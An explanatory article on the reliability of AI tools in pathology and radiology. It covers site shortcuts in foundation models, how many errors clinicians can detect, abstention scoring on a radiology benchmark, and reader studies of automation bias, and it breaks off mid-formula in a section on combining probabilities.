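A model can learn to use anything that tends to accompany a diagnosis. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) gives the example of training slides that come mostly from cancer patients at one hospital and mostly from healthy patients at another. The model can then score well by recognising each hospital's stain. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the shortcut fails when a hospital sends slides from a different mix of patients.

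Much recent research on this problem concerns foundation models, large models that developers train on many slides, usually without diagnoses, and later adapt to particular tasks. A foundation model turns each patch of tissue into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. Patches with similar embeddings are "neighbours", ideally because they show the same disease.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested this with 2,000 patches from patients with five types of cancer, supplied by five centres. For each patch, they counted how many of its 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. In nine of the ten models they tested, more neighbours shared the centre. The exception, Virchow2, had a ratio of only 1.2 in favour of cancer type.

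They then used a simple classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When it chose the wrong type, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, about one in five would have come from the same centre as the patch. For the model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

Newer models still have this problem. Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology foundation models on patches of lymph node and could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 91% to 100% accuracy. Even a model trained on ordinary photographs, which they included for comparison, reached 91%. For each patch they also calculated a margin:

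margin = (D − S) / (D + S)

For each patch, S is the average distance to the five nearest patches from other hospitals with the same diagnosis, and D is the average distance to the five nearest patches from the same hospital with a different diagnosis. The margin is (D − S) / (D + S). If a tumour patch has an average distance of 0.3 to tumour patches from other hospitals and 0.2 to normal patches from its own, its margin is (0.2 − 0.3) / (0.2 + 0.3), or −0.2. A negative margin means that the hospital affects these distances more than the disease does.

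The typical patch had a positive margin in 13 of the 20 models and a negative one in the other seven. But every model had some patches with negative margins. The share of patches with a margin of zero or below ranged from 9% in the best model to 99% in the worst.

Most of these models could still tell tumour from normal tissue very well, because an embedding can contain information about the hospital that a classifier does not use. That information becomes dangerous when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. Grisi and colleagues deliberately introduced such a correlation and steadily strengthened it, and models with lower typical margins tended to lose more accuracy.

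Standard corrections do not seem to be enough. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study by Kömen and colleagues in which none of 20 foundation models was fully robust to differences between hospitals. Accuracy still fell at some hospitals after the researchers adjusted the slides' colours and applied a statistical correction to the embeddings. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, but in the scanner study neither model size nor the amount of training data reliably predicted robustness.

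### Which errors can a clinician see?

The table sorts failures by what appears on the clinician's screen, starting with the easiest to notice.

| Failure | What the clinician sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks half a gland as cancer and half as benign | An absurd result | A look at the gland |
| It marks a fold as high-grade tumour | A mark over damaged tissue | Zooming in on the mark |
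| It grades pattern 3 as pattern 4 | A plausible grade | A specialist's opinion |
| It misses a small tumour | Tissue with no mark on it | A search of the whole slide |
| Its scores fall after a scanner change | Ordinary-looking scores | The same slides scanned on both machines |
| It clears a slide that contains cancer | Nothing, because no clinician sees the slide | A check on a sample of cleared slides |

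A pathologist can reject the split gland without knowing the right diagnosis, because a real gland would not look like that. She can usually recognise a fold too, if she takes the time to look. A wrong grade is harder to detect because pathologists themselves often disagree about patterns 3 and 4. Saraf and colleagues cite a central review of 96 prostate biopsies that found complete agreement in only 72% of cases, and most of the differences were between these two patterns. When the pathologist thinks a tumour is pattern 3 and the software marks it as pattern 4, she cannot tell from the disagreement which of them is wrong.

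Whether an error is noticed also depends on who reads the image. Eleven pathologists read the 150 slides in Saraf's study without the software, and a majority missed each of two small cancers that both the specialists and the software found. If the software had missed them too, most of these pathologists would have had no reason to suspect an error.

Clinicians cannot notice an algorithm's error on a slide that nobody reads. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether their model could remove low-risk biopsies from pathologists' routine work. At three hospitals, it identified 77% of the biopsies without cancer as safe to exclude. Its negative predictive value, the share of excluded biopsies that had no cancer, was 95.3%, so about 47 of every 1,000 excluded biopsies did contain cancer. That error rate makes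 it hard to accept the researchers' description of these biopsies as "safely excluded". The researchers could count the errors because they had a reference diagnosis for every case, but a hospital that stopped reading the excluded biopsies would usually learn of a missed cancer only when the patient came back.

### What a hundred correct answers show

A pathologist who has seen an algorithm get 100 slides right will probably feel that she knows it well. But if the algorithm's error rate is p and the slides are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n slides is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

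(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to p = 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 100 slides without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

The same rule applies to published results. The prostate tool missed none of 109 cancers, so it could still miss up to about 2.7% of similar ones. Saraf and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100% for its sensitivity, but 109 slides cannot rule out future misses. They do not explain how they calculated the interval, but repeatedly resampling the same slides would give this result, because none of the 109 cancers was missed.

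Rare failures are even easier to overlook. If a model is wrong every time on a tumour type that appears on one slide in 200, a pathologist has a 61% chance of not seeing that tumour in her first 100 slides. In that case, her good experience with the model is no evidence that it can recognise the tumour.

The rule also assumes that she notices every error. If she notices only one in five, seeing no errors in 100 slides is compatible with an error rate as high as about 15%, because the limit becomes 3 / (100 × 0.2). The errors she does notice will mostly be the obvious ones, such as marks on folds. She may conclude that the model has trouble with folds but grades well, even though she has had no way to check its grades. And if the laboratory changes its scanner or stain, her earlier experience may no longer apply.

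### When a model can decline to answer

If a model could decline the cases it is likely to get wrong, clinicians could diagnose some of them themselves instead of receiving a wrong answer they might not notice. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a set of difficult cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests how well general AI models decline such cases. These are models like those behind chatbots, not products built for one diagnosis.

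The first version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) had 50 cases and measured only whether the diagnosis was right. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracies of 83% for expert radiologists, 45% for trainees and 51% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The best earlier model, GPT-5, had reached 30%.

RadLE 2.0 (2026) has 200 cases, and the lab has tested 16 models on it. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a model must rate its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know". A correct high-confidence answer earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

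Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists', but not the best score. Suppose every answer is given with full confidence, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong, while a declined case scores zero. A model that answers all 200 cases and gets 120 right and 80 wrong scores 400. A model that gets 110 right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 70 scores 900. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the models trained specifically for medicine scored badly. The Decoder reports that they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

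The scoring still encourages guessing. A right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so a model benefits from answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is too low if a wrong diagnosis does more harm than a right one does good. The lab chose difficult cases, so the results cannot show how often these models would be wrong in ordinary practice. They also do not show whether clinicians would make better decisions if they saw the confidence ratings.

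### Finding limits that no single user could see

Stratified testing means measuring accuracy separately for each type of case that might cause trouble, such as a rare subtype or images from a particular scanner. To estimate an accuracy of about 50% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need roughly 96 cases of a subtype. If the subtype makes up 5% of biopsies, they would have to collect about 1,900 consecutive biopsies to get that many, so searching the archive for the subtype is usually quicker.

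Xu and colleagues tested their breast model separately on biopsies that pathologists had reported as difficult. One task was to predict from an ordinary H&E slide whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which helps doctors choose treatment. At one hospital, the AUC was 0.841 for biopsies with too little tissue and 0.835 for all biopsies. This is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the small biopsies was 0.724 to 0.933, so the model could still be considerably worse on them. The test also covered only difficulties that pathologists had already noticed. Grisi and colleagues suggest looking for other difficulties by examining the patches with the lowest margins, but they have not yet shown that this works.

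In local validation, a hospital tests the algorithm on its own slides before relying on it. The hospital should run the test with the threshold it intends to use, as Xu and colleagues did in their three-hospital test, because a threshold chosen to suit the test slides will make the results look too good. Before replacing a scanner, the hospital can scan a few hundred slides on both machines and compare the scores to see whether they shift, even if nobody knows the correct diagnoses. Saraf and colleagues say that hospitals should validate the algorithm again after even minor changes to local procedures or equipment.

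Monitoring continues after the algorithm is in use, most simply by counting the slides it flags. If a laboratory processes 400 slides a week and the software normally flags 20% of them, the weekly count should usually fall between about 64 and 96. A count of 110 in the week after a change of stain is a reason to investigate, although the mix of patients may also have changed. A pathologist reading a few dozen of those slides would probably not notice the difference.

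To detect a low, steady rate of missed cancers, someone has to reread a random sample of the slides the software left unmarked, because counting flags will not reveal them. If 600 such slides contain no missed cancer, then by the rule of three the miss rate among unmarked slides is below about 0.5%. One pathologist could reread that many in a year at 12 a week. Checking rare tumours takes much longer. A hospital that sees two cases of a tumour type each year would need 15 years to collect 30, whereas 30 similar hospitals that pooled their results would have about 60 after the first year.

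## Do clinicians catch the algorithm's mistakes?

A pathologist who zooms in on a mark over folded tissue can see that the software is wrong, but she may not zoom in. Researchers use reader studies to measure how often clinicians reject wrong outputs. In four studies with enough data to calculate this, clinicians gave the right answer in about 20% to 60% of the readings in which the algorithm was wrong. Some of this variation reflects differences between clinicians, but more of it seems to come from which cases the algorithm got wrong.

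### Two liver cancers

Hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma are the two most common cancers that start in the liver. Confusing them can harm the patient, because a transplant is an accepted treatment for the first but often unsuitable for the second. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists at Stanford to tell them apart on 80 slides, 40 of each. Each pathologist read every slide twice, at least two weeks apart, once alone and once with the deep learning assistant. With the assistant, the pathologist cropped a patch of tumour from the slide and uploaded it, and the software returned a probability for each cancer and a heatmap.

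The pathologists were right in 90% of readings alone and 91% with the assistant, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The model by itself was right 84% of the time. The small average change hides two large ones. When the model was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 4.3 times as high with the assistant as without it. When the model was wrong, they were about a quarter as high. The effect was largest for grade 3 tumours, whose cells have lost most of the features that show where they came from:

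| Tumours | Accuracy alone, all slides | With the assistant, model right | With the assistant, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | 92% | 98% | 65% |
| Grade 3 | 76% | 95% | 31% |

The drop from 76% to 31% on the hardest tumours may overstate the effect of wrong advice, because the 76% covers all grade 3 slides, including those the model got right. A fair comparison would use the same pathologists' unaided accuracy on only the slides the model got wrong, which may also be harder for people. If that accuracy were only 50%, the wrong advice would have lowered it by 19 percentage points instead of 45.

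The article does not give that percentage, but it does give the odds ratio for wrong predictions, 0.253. This is a fair comparison because it uses the same pathologists' readings of the same slides. The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the percentage. The model was wrong in 139 of the 880 assisted readings, and the pathologists were right in 79 of those, or 57%. Their odds of being right were therefore 79 to 60, or 1.32, and dividing by 0.253 gives odds of about 5.2 without the assistant, or an accuracy of 84%. The true figure is probably a little lower, because ratios from this kind of statistical model tend to be more extreme than the raw counts. Wrong advice therefore seems to have lowered accuracy from roughly 80% to 57%, which is a serious loss, though smaller than the grade 3 figures suggest. Kiani and colleagues put the individual readings online, so anyone could calculate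 the exact number.

For grade 3 tumours, the percentages and their confidence intervals fit only one set of counts, in which the pathologists were right in 84 of 110 readings alone and 82 of 110 with the assistant. These were the tumours where they most needed help, and the wrong advice cancelled out all the benefit of the correct advice.

The article also reports a significant gain in accuracy for nine of the 11 pathologists. That analysis leaves out two who had recently finished training and did not fit the study's experience groups. These two were the most accurate readers working alone (97%), and their accuracy fell to 93% with the assistant.

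This was an early experiment, with a network trained on patches from only 20 slides. The pathologists had no clinical history, scans or extra stains, all of which would normally help them check a doubtful prediction. They also chose the patches that the model analysed, so some of its errors may have occurred because a pathologist misunderstood a slide and picked an unhelpful patch.

### When the model's errors fall on hard cases

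An experiment in lung pathology published six years later shows how large the difference in difficulty can be. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested their model, PulmoFoundation, with eight pathologists and 658 cases. The pathologists' four tasks included deciding whether a frozen section (tissue frozen for a quick diagnosis during surgery) was malignant and where a tumour in the lung had spread from. Each pathologist read all the cases with and without the model, four weeks apart.

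With the model, the pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and all eight improved. The largest gains were in finding the origin of a metastasis (78.4% to 90.1%) and in reading frozen sections (76.8% to 88.0%). In 477 of the 5,264 assisted readings, a pathologist who had been wrong alone was right with the model, and the reverse happened in 32.

The model's prediction was wrong in 120 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In those 120, the pathologists gave the right diagnosis 26 times (22%) and the model's wrong diagnosis 93 times. These 93 errors are weak evidence of severe automation bias, because in 81 of them the same pathologist had already been wrong without the model. The other 12 were negative consultations, in which the pathologist switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

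These counts limit how accurate the pathologists could have been alone. They had been right in the 12 readings that they later got wrong with the model. At most, they had also been right in the 26 that they got right with the model and the one in which they chose a different wrong answer. Their accuracy alone was therefore at most 39 of 120, or 33%, compared with 83% for all cases. A researcher who compared their 22% accuracy with the model to the 83% would blame the model for a drop that was mostly due to harder cases.

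Guo and colleagues report the 12 harmful switches as 0.2% of all assisted readings. That share is low mainly because the model was seldom wrong. The switches make up 10% of the readings in which the model's prediction was wrong, and at least 31% (12 of 39) of those in which the pathologist had been right without assistance.

That was a poor result for those patients, but it doesn't mean the pathologists were careless. The same counts imply that when the model's prediction differed from a pathologist's unaided diagnosis, the model was right at least 95% of the time. Deferring to it was therefore sensible unless there was some sign that a particular prediction was wrong.

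The team that built PulmoFoundation also ran the trial. To its credit, it published the counts of harmful switches, but an independent team might have chosen other cases or tasks. In a separate study of patients in routine care, the model wrongly predicted lymph node spread in 95 of 300 patients whose cancer had not spread there. The trial did not include that task, and pathologists who used the model for it would face far more wrong predictions. The trial also provides little evidence on wrong predictions. If all eight pathologists saw the same prediction for each case, the 120 readings come from just 15 cases.

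### Invented advice in mammography

Researchers who use a real model cannot choose which images it gets wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by making up the model's suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to put mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and told them that an AI system had suggested the category shown beside each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

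When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists chose correctly about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced about 25% and the very experienced about 45%.

All the radiologists read with suggestions on the screen, so the study did not measure their unaided accuracy on the 12 mammograms. Some of the drop may therefore be due to difficult images, as in the lung trial. That is less likely here, though, because researchers can attach a false suggestion to any image, while a real model's errors tend to occur more often on confusing cases. Difficulty could explain the whole drop from 80% to 20% only if the 12 images were exceptionally hard. The score also counts every wrong category as an error, although neighbouring categories sometimes lead to the same action.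 Categories 4 and 5, for example, both normally lead to a biopsy.

The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists reason to think the system was more reliable than it turned out to be. A system that is wrong 30% of the time, as this one was afterwards, would get its first ten cases right only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). No group started with a mix of correct and incorrect suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much this mattered.

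Sánchez's review includes this experiment among its nine main studies and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or ones with limited designs. The mammography figures are good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experienced radiologists, but a hospital's own radiologists may follow wrong advice at a different rate.

### Missed cancers of the larynx

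In the liver and lung trials, pathologists mostly had to choose between cancers, but missing a cancer altogether is a more dangerous mistake. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, gave eight French pathologists 115 slides of larynx biopsies to classify as normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal growth that can turn into cancer), or invasive carcinoma. Each pathologist read the slides with and without a model, at least two weeks apart. The model's diagnosis came with a confidence score, shown as a percentage and labelled "high" or "low".

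Thirty-nine slides showed carcinoma, giving 312 assisted readings. The pathologists missed the carcinoma in 35 of these, compared with about 54 of the 312 readings without the model. In 19 of the 35, the model had missed it too. Those 19 readings came from six slides, and the model's confidence was low on all six. Several of these biopsies had crushed tissue or tangential cuts, and in one the cancer lay beneath a normal-looking surface.

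Of the 19 misses that Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues call "induced errors", only five were carcinomas that the pathologists had correctly diagnosed when working alone. They had missed the other 14 without any influence from the model, so the term is too strong for most of the misses. The six slides were also the only carcinoma slides that the model missed, so pathologists saw a wrong prediction for a carcinoma in 48 assisted readings. They still found the cancer in 29 of these readings (60%) and dropped a correct diagnosis in 5 (10%).

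Five cancers were still missed despite the low-confidence label. According to Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, the less experienced pathologists ignored the label. Two of them accepted predictions of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue for slides that showed carcinoma. A head and neck specialist rejected a low-grade prediction and chose high-grade dysplasia, which was also wrong but less likely to leave the patient untreated. These are only a few readings, and nobody reports asking the pathologists whether they had noticed the label. They may have noticed it and still been unable to recognise the cancer, because a low score means only that the prediction is doubtful.

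Pathologists were better at catching errors in the other direction. The model called three high-grade dysplasias carcinoma, twice with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. (The model's published specificity implies six false alarms for carcinoma, so the count of three may be wrong.)

According to the article's summary, assisted pathologists were more accurate on high-grade dysplasia, but the summary doesn't specify the comparison. They scored 80.3%, which was significantly higher than the model alone (77.4%, p = 0.003) but not significantly higher than the pathologists alone (78.8%, p = 0.119). A hospital that already employs pathologists needs to know whether the model improves their accuracy, and for high-grade dysplasia the experiment did not show that it does. For carcinoma, assisted pathologists scored 92.7%, compared with 90.2% for unaided pathologists (p = 0.041).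 But the researchers used a one-sided test, which assumes that only an improvement matters. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

### Estimates under time pressure

The experiment on tumour-cell percentages by Rosbach and colleagues, discussed in the first section, also tested the effect of time pressure. Its 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage in 20 image patches, first without help and then two weeks later with a program's estimate on the screen. The program was a real model that was highly accurate on about half the patches and far off on many of the others.

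With the program's help, the participants' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But switching to the program's side of the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing didn't help them classify samples more accurately. They switched 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong.

Those 38, out of 560 assisted estimates, give the 7% rate from the first section. The researchers do not say how many of the 560 were made with the program's estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. If that happened on five patches, the participants would have seen 140 wrong estimates and switched on 27% of them. If it happened on ten, the rate would be 14%. The program was accurate on about half the patches, so the number of such patches is unlikely to be much above ten.

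Some of the 38 switches may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings. Nobody made a second set of unaided estimates, so the experiment cannot separate this inconsistency from the program's influence. In the lung trial, pathologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one at least 19 times when shown a correct prediction, so some changes have causes other than following the prediction.

Half of the estimates in each round had a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were equally common with and without it, at 19 of 280 each. Those made under time pressure missed the true value by 28 points on average, compared with 19 points for those made without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the errors varied so much that a difference this large could arise by chance about one time in five.

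There is better evidence that hurried participants relied more on the program in general. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017) on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise for harmful switches alone, from 0.58 to 0.65. More reliance helps when the program is right, so the finding does not show that hurried pathologists catch fewer mistakes. Outside medicine, some experiments have found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others less. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy department, where the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting.

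Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the program (p = 0.050), while those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. The experiment does not show whether relying on the program made participants more confident in their assisted estimates or confidence in the program led them to rely on it.

### When the clinician and the algorithm agree on the wrong answer

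A negative consultation begins with a disagreement, which at least gives the clinician a reason to look again. She has no such reason when the algorithm repeats her own mistake. This was more common in two of the pathology trials. It happened in 81 of the 93 readings in which lung pathologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis, and with 14 of the 19 laryngeal carcinomas that both the model and the pathologist missed.

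Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for it in what appears to be the same set of tumour-cell estimates. They took readings in which the participant's first and final estimates were both more than five points off, and split them into two groups. In 78 readings, the program's estimate was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In the other 139, it was further from the first estimate.

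The researchers then calculated how much the participant's first estimate and the program's estimate each contributed to the final one. When the program's error was similar to the participant's, the program's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the participant's had 0.25. When the program's estimate was further from the participant's, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants were also more confident when the program agreed with them, rating their confidence at 3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2 when it didn't.

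The higher confidence is plausible, but the weights are less convincing. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the program gives 45% and she settles on 44%, the two starting numbers are too close to show reliably which one influenced her. The analysis also included only readings in which the final estimate was still wrong. This excludes cases in which a pathologist saw a similar estimate, had second thoughts and corrected herself, so the analysis may overstate how often agreement with the program keeps pathologists from reconsidering.

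They also concluded that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, but their result may mean only that hurried participants gave the program more weight, which the researchers had already found. They measured how much the distance between the final estimate and the program's grew with the distance between the first estimate and the program's. The slope was 0.65 without time pressure and 0.56 with it. Participants who always moved 35% of the way to the program's estimate would produce a slope of 0.65, and those who always moved 44% of the way would produce a slope of 0.56.

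An algorithm that agrees with a clinician's wrong answer may do harm by making her more certain. A trial can miss this harm, because she was wrong without the algorithm too. A pathologist who is unsure about a biopsy can order another stain or show it to a colleague, but she may not bother if the software agrees with her. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of ear infections in which almost no doctors changed a wrong decision after an AI system confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. None of the pathology trials let participants order a stain or ask a colleague, so none could measure whether the software's agreement stops them from doing so.

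### Does experience help?

The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In the liver study, wrong predictions lowered accuracy at every level of experience, including among specialists who had diagnosed these cancers for at least eight years.

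More experienced participants also relied less on the program when estimating tumour-cell percentages. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15. The difference between someone with under five years and someone with over 15 would be 0.18, although only two participants had under five years. The measure covers reliance on good advice as well as bad, so a pathologist who ignored all the advice would get the best score. Lower reliance therefore doesn't by itself show that experience protects against automation bias, although it is often interpreted that way. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists may make too little use of accurate advice.

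Years of experience are also a poor measure of skill at a specific task. In the liver study, three pathologists with 16 to 29 years of practice in other specialties, who had not diagnosed liver cancers for at least five years, were right in 84% of their unaided readings, slightly less often than the trainees (86%). A senior pathologist who covers an unfamiliar specialty at night may depend on the algorithm as much as a trainee does, and her colleagues may be less likely to check her work.

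Even a clear advantage for experts could mean either that they are better at standing by a correct judgment or that they reach one more often. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare experts and novices only on readings that both had got right alone. The lung trial has just 12 harmful switches among eight pathologists, too few for that comparison. The four junior pathologists did gain more from the model overall (12.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the four seniors), as one would expect when the model is nearly always right and juniors have more errors to correct.

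### Why the estimates differ so much

The table puts the five experiments side by side. For the larynx, it covers only slides that showed carcinoma.

| Experiment | Assisted readings with wrong advice | Right answer despite wrong advice | Right-to-wrong switches, share of wrong-advice readings | Right-to-wrong switches, share of all assisted readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, 2020 | 16% | 57% | Not reported | Not reported |
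| Mammography, 2023 | 30% | About 20% to 45% | No unaided readings | No unaided readings |
| Larynx, 2025 | 15% | 60% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Tumour-cell percentage, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 7% |
| Lung, 2026 | 2.3% | 22% | 10% | 0.2% |

In both experiments, pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis in about 10% of the readings with wrong advice. As a share of all readings (last column), these switches were eight times as common with the larynx model as with the lung model (1.6% compared with 0.2%), nearly all because the larynx model was wrong more often. The match at 10% may be partly luck, since it depends on 17 switches in total, but the share of all readings is a poor guide to how clinicians behave. If a hospital replaced its model with one that made half as many errors, that share would probably fall by about half even if its pathologists became no better at spotting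 mistakes.

The share of right answers despite wrong advice depends heavily on how hard the cases are. By that measure, the lung pathologists did much worse than the larynx pathologists (22% compared with 60%), but at least two-thirds of the lung readings in question had been wrong without the model too. A very accurate model may err only on the hardest cases, so the share of its errors that clinicians catch could fall as models improve, even while patients receive better diagnoses.

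Researchers could remove the effect of case difficulty by showing the same case with correct advice to some readers and wrong advice to others, chosen at random. That requires inventing advice for at least some cases. If the invented errors look implausible, clinicians will catch more of them than of a real model's errors, but if the errors fall on images that a real model would never get wrong, clinicians may miss them because they have no reason to be suspicious. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which expert pathologists who were labelling dividing cells let through many false labels that the researchers had added on purpose.

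How reliable the system has seemed so far probably matters too. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and the lung pathologists saw a wrong prediction only about once in 44 cases. In the liver study, the pathologists practised on four slides whose diagnosis they already knew, so they could see whether the model was right. None of the five experiments compared readers who had seen different track records, so we don't yet know how much of the difference between the experiments' results this explains.

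## Do clinicians make use of correct advice?

Clinicians who follow some of an algorithm's wrong advice also fail to use much of its correct advice. In the lung pathology trial from the previous section, the model was right in roughly 800 readings that pathologists had got wrong on their own. The published counts imply that the pathologists accepted the correction in only about 59% of these, although the model was seldom wrong.

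Radiologists can also fail to make full use of correct advice. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025), 11 radiologists looked at brain scans taken without contrast dye and predicted whether a tumour would light up once the dye was injected. Their accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.3% with a model's help, but the model alone reached 82.4%. (The published sensitivity and specificity imply slightly lower accuracy for the radiologists, about 66% without help and 73% with it.) Their sensitivity rose from 80% to 89%, close to the model's 92%, but their specificity rose only from 52% to 57%, far below the model's 73%. They seem to have accepted the model's advice much more readily when it predicted that a tumour would light up than when it predicted that it wouldn't.

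Neither study shows how clinicians weigh an algorithm's opinion against their own. A much larger experiment with chest X-rays tried to measure this.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 radiologists on 324 past cases from Stanford's health system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of a hospital group in Vietnam. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

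The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which estimated the probability of each finding from the image alone. Radiologists read the X-rays alone, with the AI's estimates, with the clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For the reference standard, five chest specialists at another hospital gave their own probabilities, and a finding counted as present if their average was above 50%.

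The team ran the experiment in three ways, because each has a different weakness:

| Radiologists | What each one read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 cases once, 15 in each condition | Nobody read the same case with and without the AI |
| 33 | 60 cases four times, once in each condition, at least two weeks apart | Readers might remember a case |
| 35 | 50 cases without the AI, then the same cases with it | The AI always came with a second look |

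The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Combining both opinions optimally would have raised it to 0.88. Seeing the AI's estimates reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but the radiologists became no more accurate. Their average error, the distance between their probability and the panel's verdict of 0 or 1, was 0.226 with the X-ray alone. The AI changed it by +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so an average improvement of more than about 3% is unlikely. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

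The average combines two opposite effects. The radiologists' accuracy improved when the AI estimated a very low probability that a finding was present, but got worse when the estimate was in the middle of the range.

The AI's advantage over the radiologists depends on the reference standard. When the team replaced the specialists' verdict with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. That standard favours the radiologists because it reflects any habits they share, but the result shows that some of the AI's "correct" advice was correct only according to one panel. The finding that AI assistance had no average benefit depends less on the standard. Under most of the alternatives, the average effect was also close to zero, and under the least favourable one, the AI appeared to make the radiologists worse.

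### Combining two probabilities

Even a radiologist who trusts the AI completely may not know how to use the probability it gives. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. For one patient, the radiologist puts the probability at 30% and the AI puts it at 70%. Both are well calibrated, so 30% of the patients she rates at 30% have the finding, as do 70% of those the AI rates at 70%.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

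- base rate: 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9
- radiologist: 0.30 / 0.70 = 3/7
- AI: 0.70 / 0.30 = 7/3

The AI's evidence has raised the odds from 1/9 to 7/3, which means multiplying them by 21. If its evidence is independent of hers given the diagnosis, she can multiply her own odds by the same factor:

3/7 × 21 = 9

Odds of 9 correspond to a probability of 9/10, or 90%. This is higher than either estimate because the radiologist and the AI each found evidence that raised the probability above 10%, and the two sets of evidence add to each other.

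Now suppose that the AI has already used everything the radiologist saw. Her 30% then adds nothing, and the right answer is 70%. (If she had instead used everything that the AI saw, it would be 30%.)

She cannot tell from the two numbers which answer is right. Suppose she gives 30% to 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have the finding and 700 do not. The table shows how many of these patients might get 70% from the AI.

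| | With the finding | Without it | Share with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 126 of 300 | 14 of 700 | 90% |
| AI has used everything she saw | 49 of 300 | 21 of 700 | 70% |

For every patient in the last three columns, she sees the same 30% and 70%. To find out which row applies, she would need the diagnoses of many earlier patients with this pair of estimates. Knowing what the AI had access to would give her a rough idea. Their evidence overlaps a lot if both estimates are based on the same shadow, and much less if hers depends mostly on a fever recorded in the notes.

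### Two errors that partly cancel

To describe what the radiologists did with the AI's estimates, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model that can be written as

final odds = (radiologist's odds)^d × (AI's factor)^b

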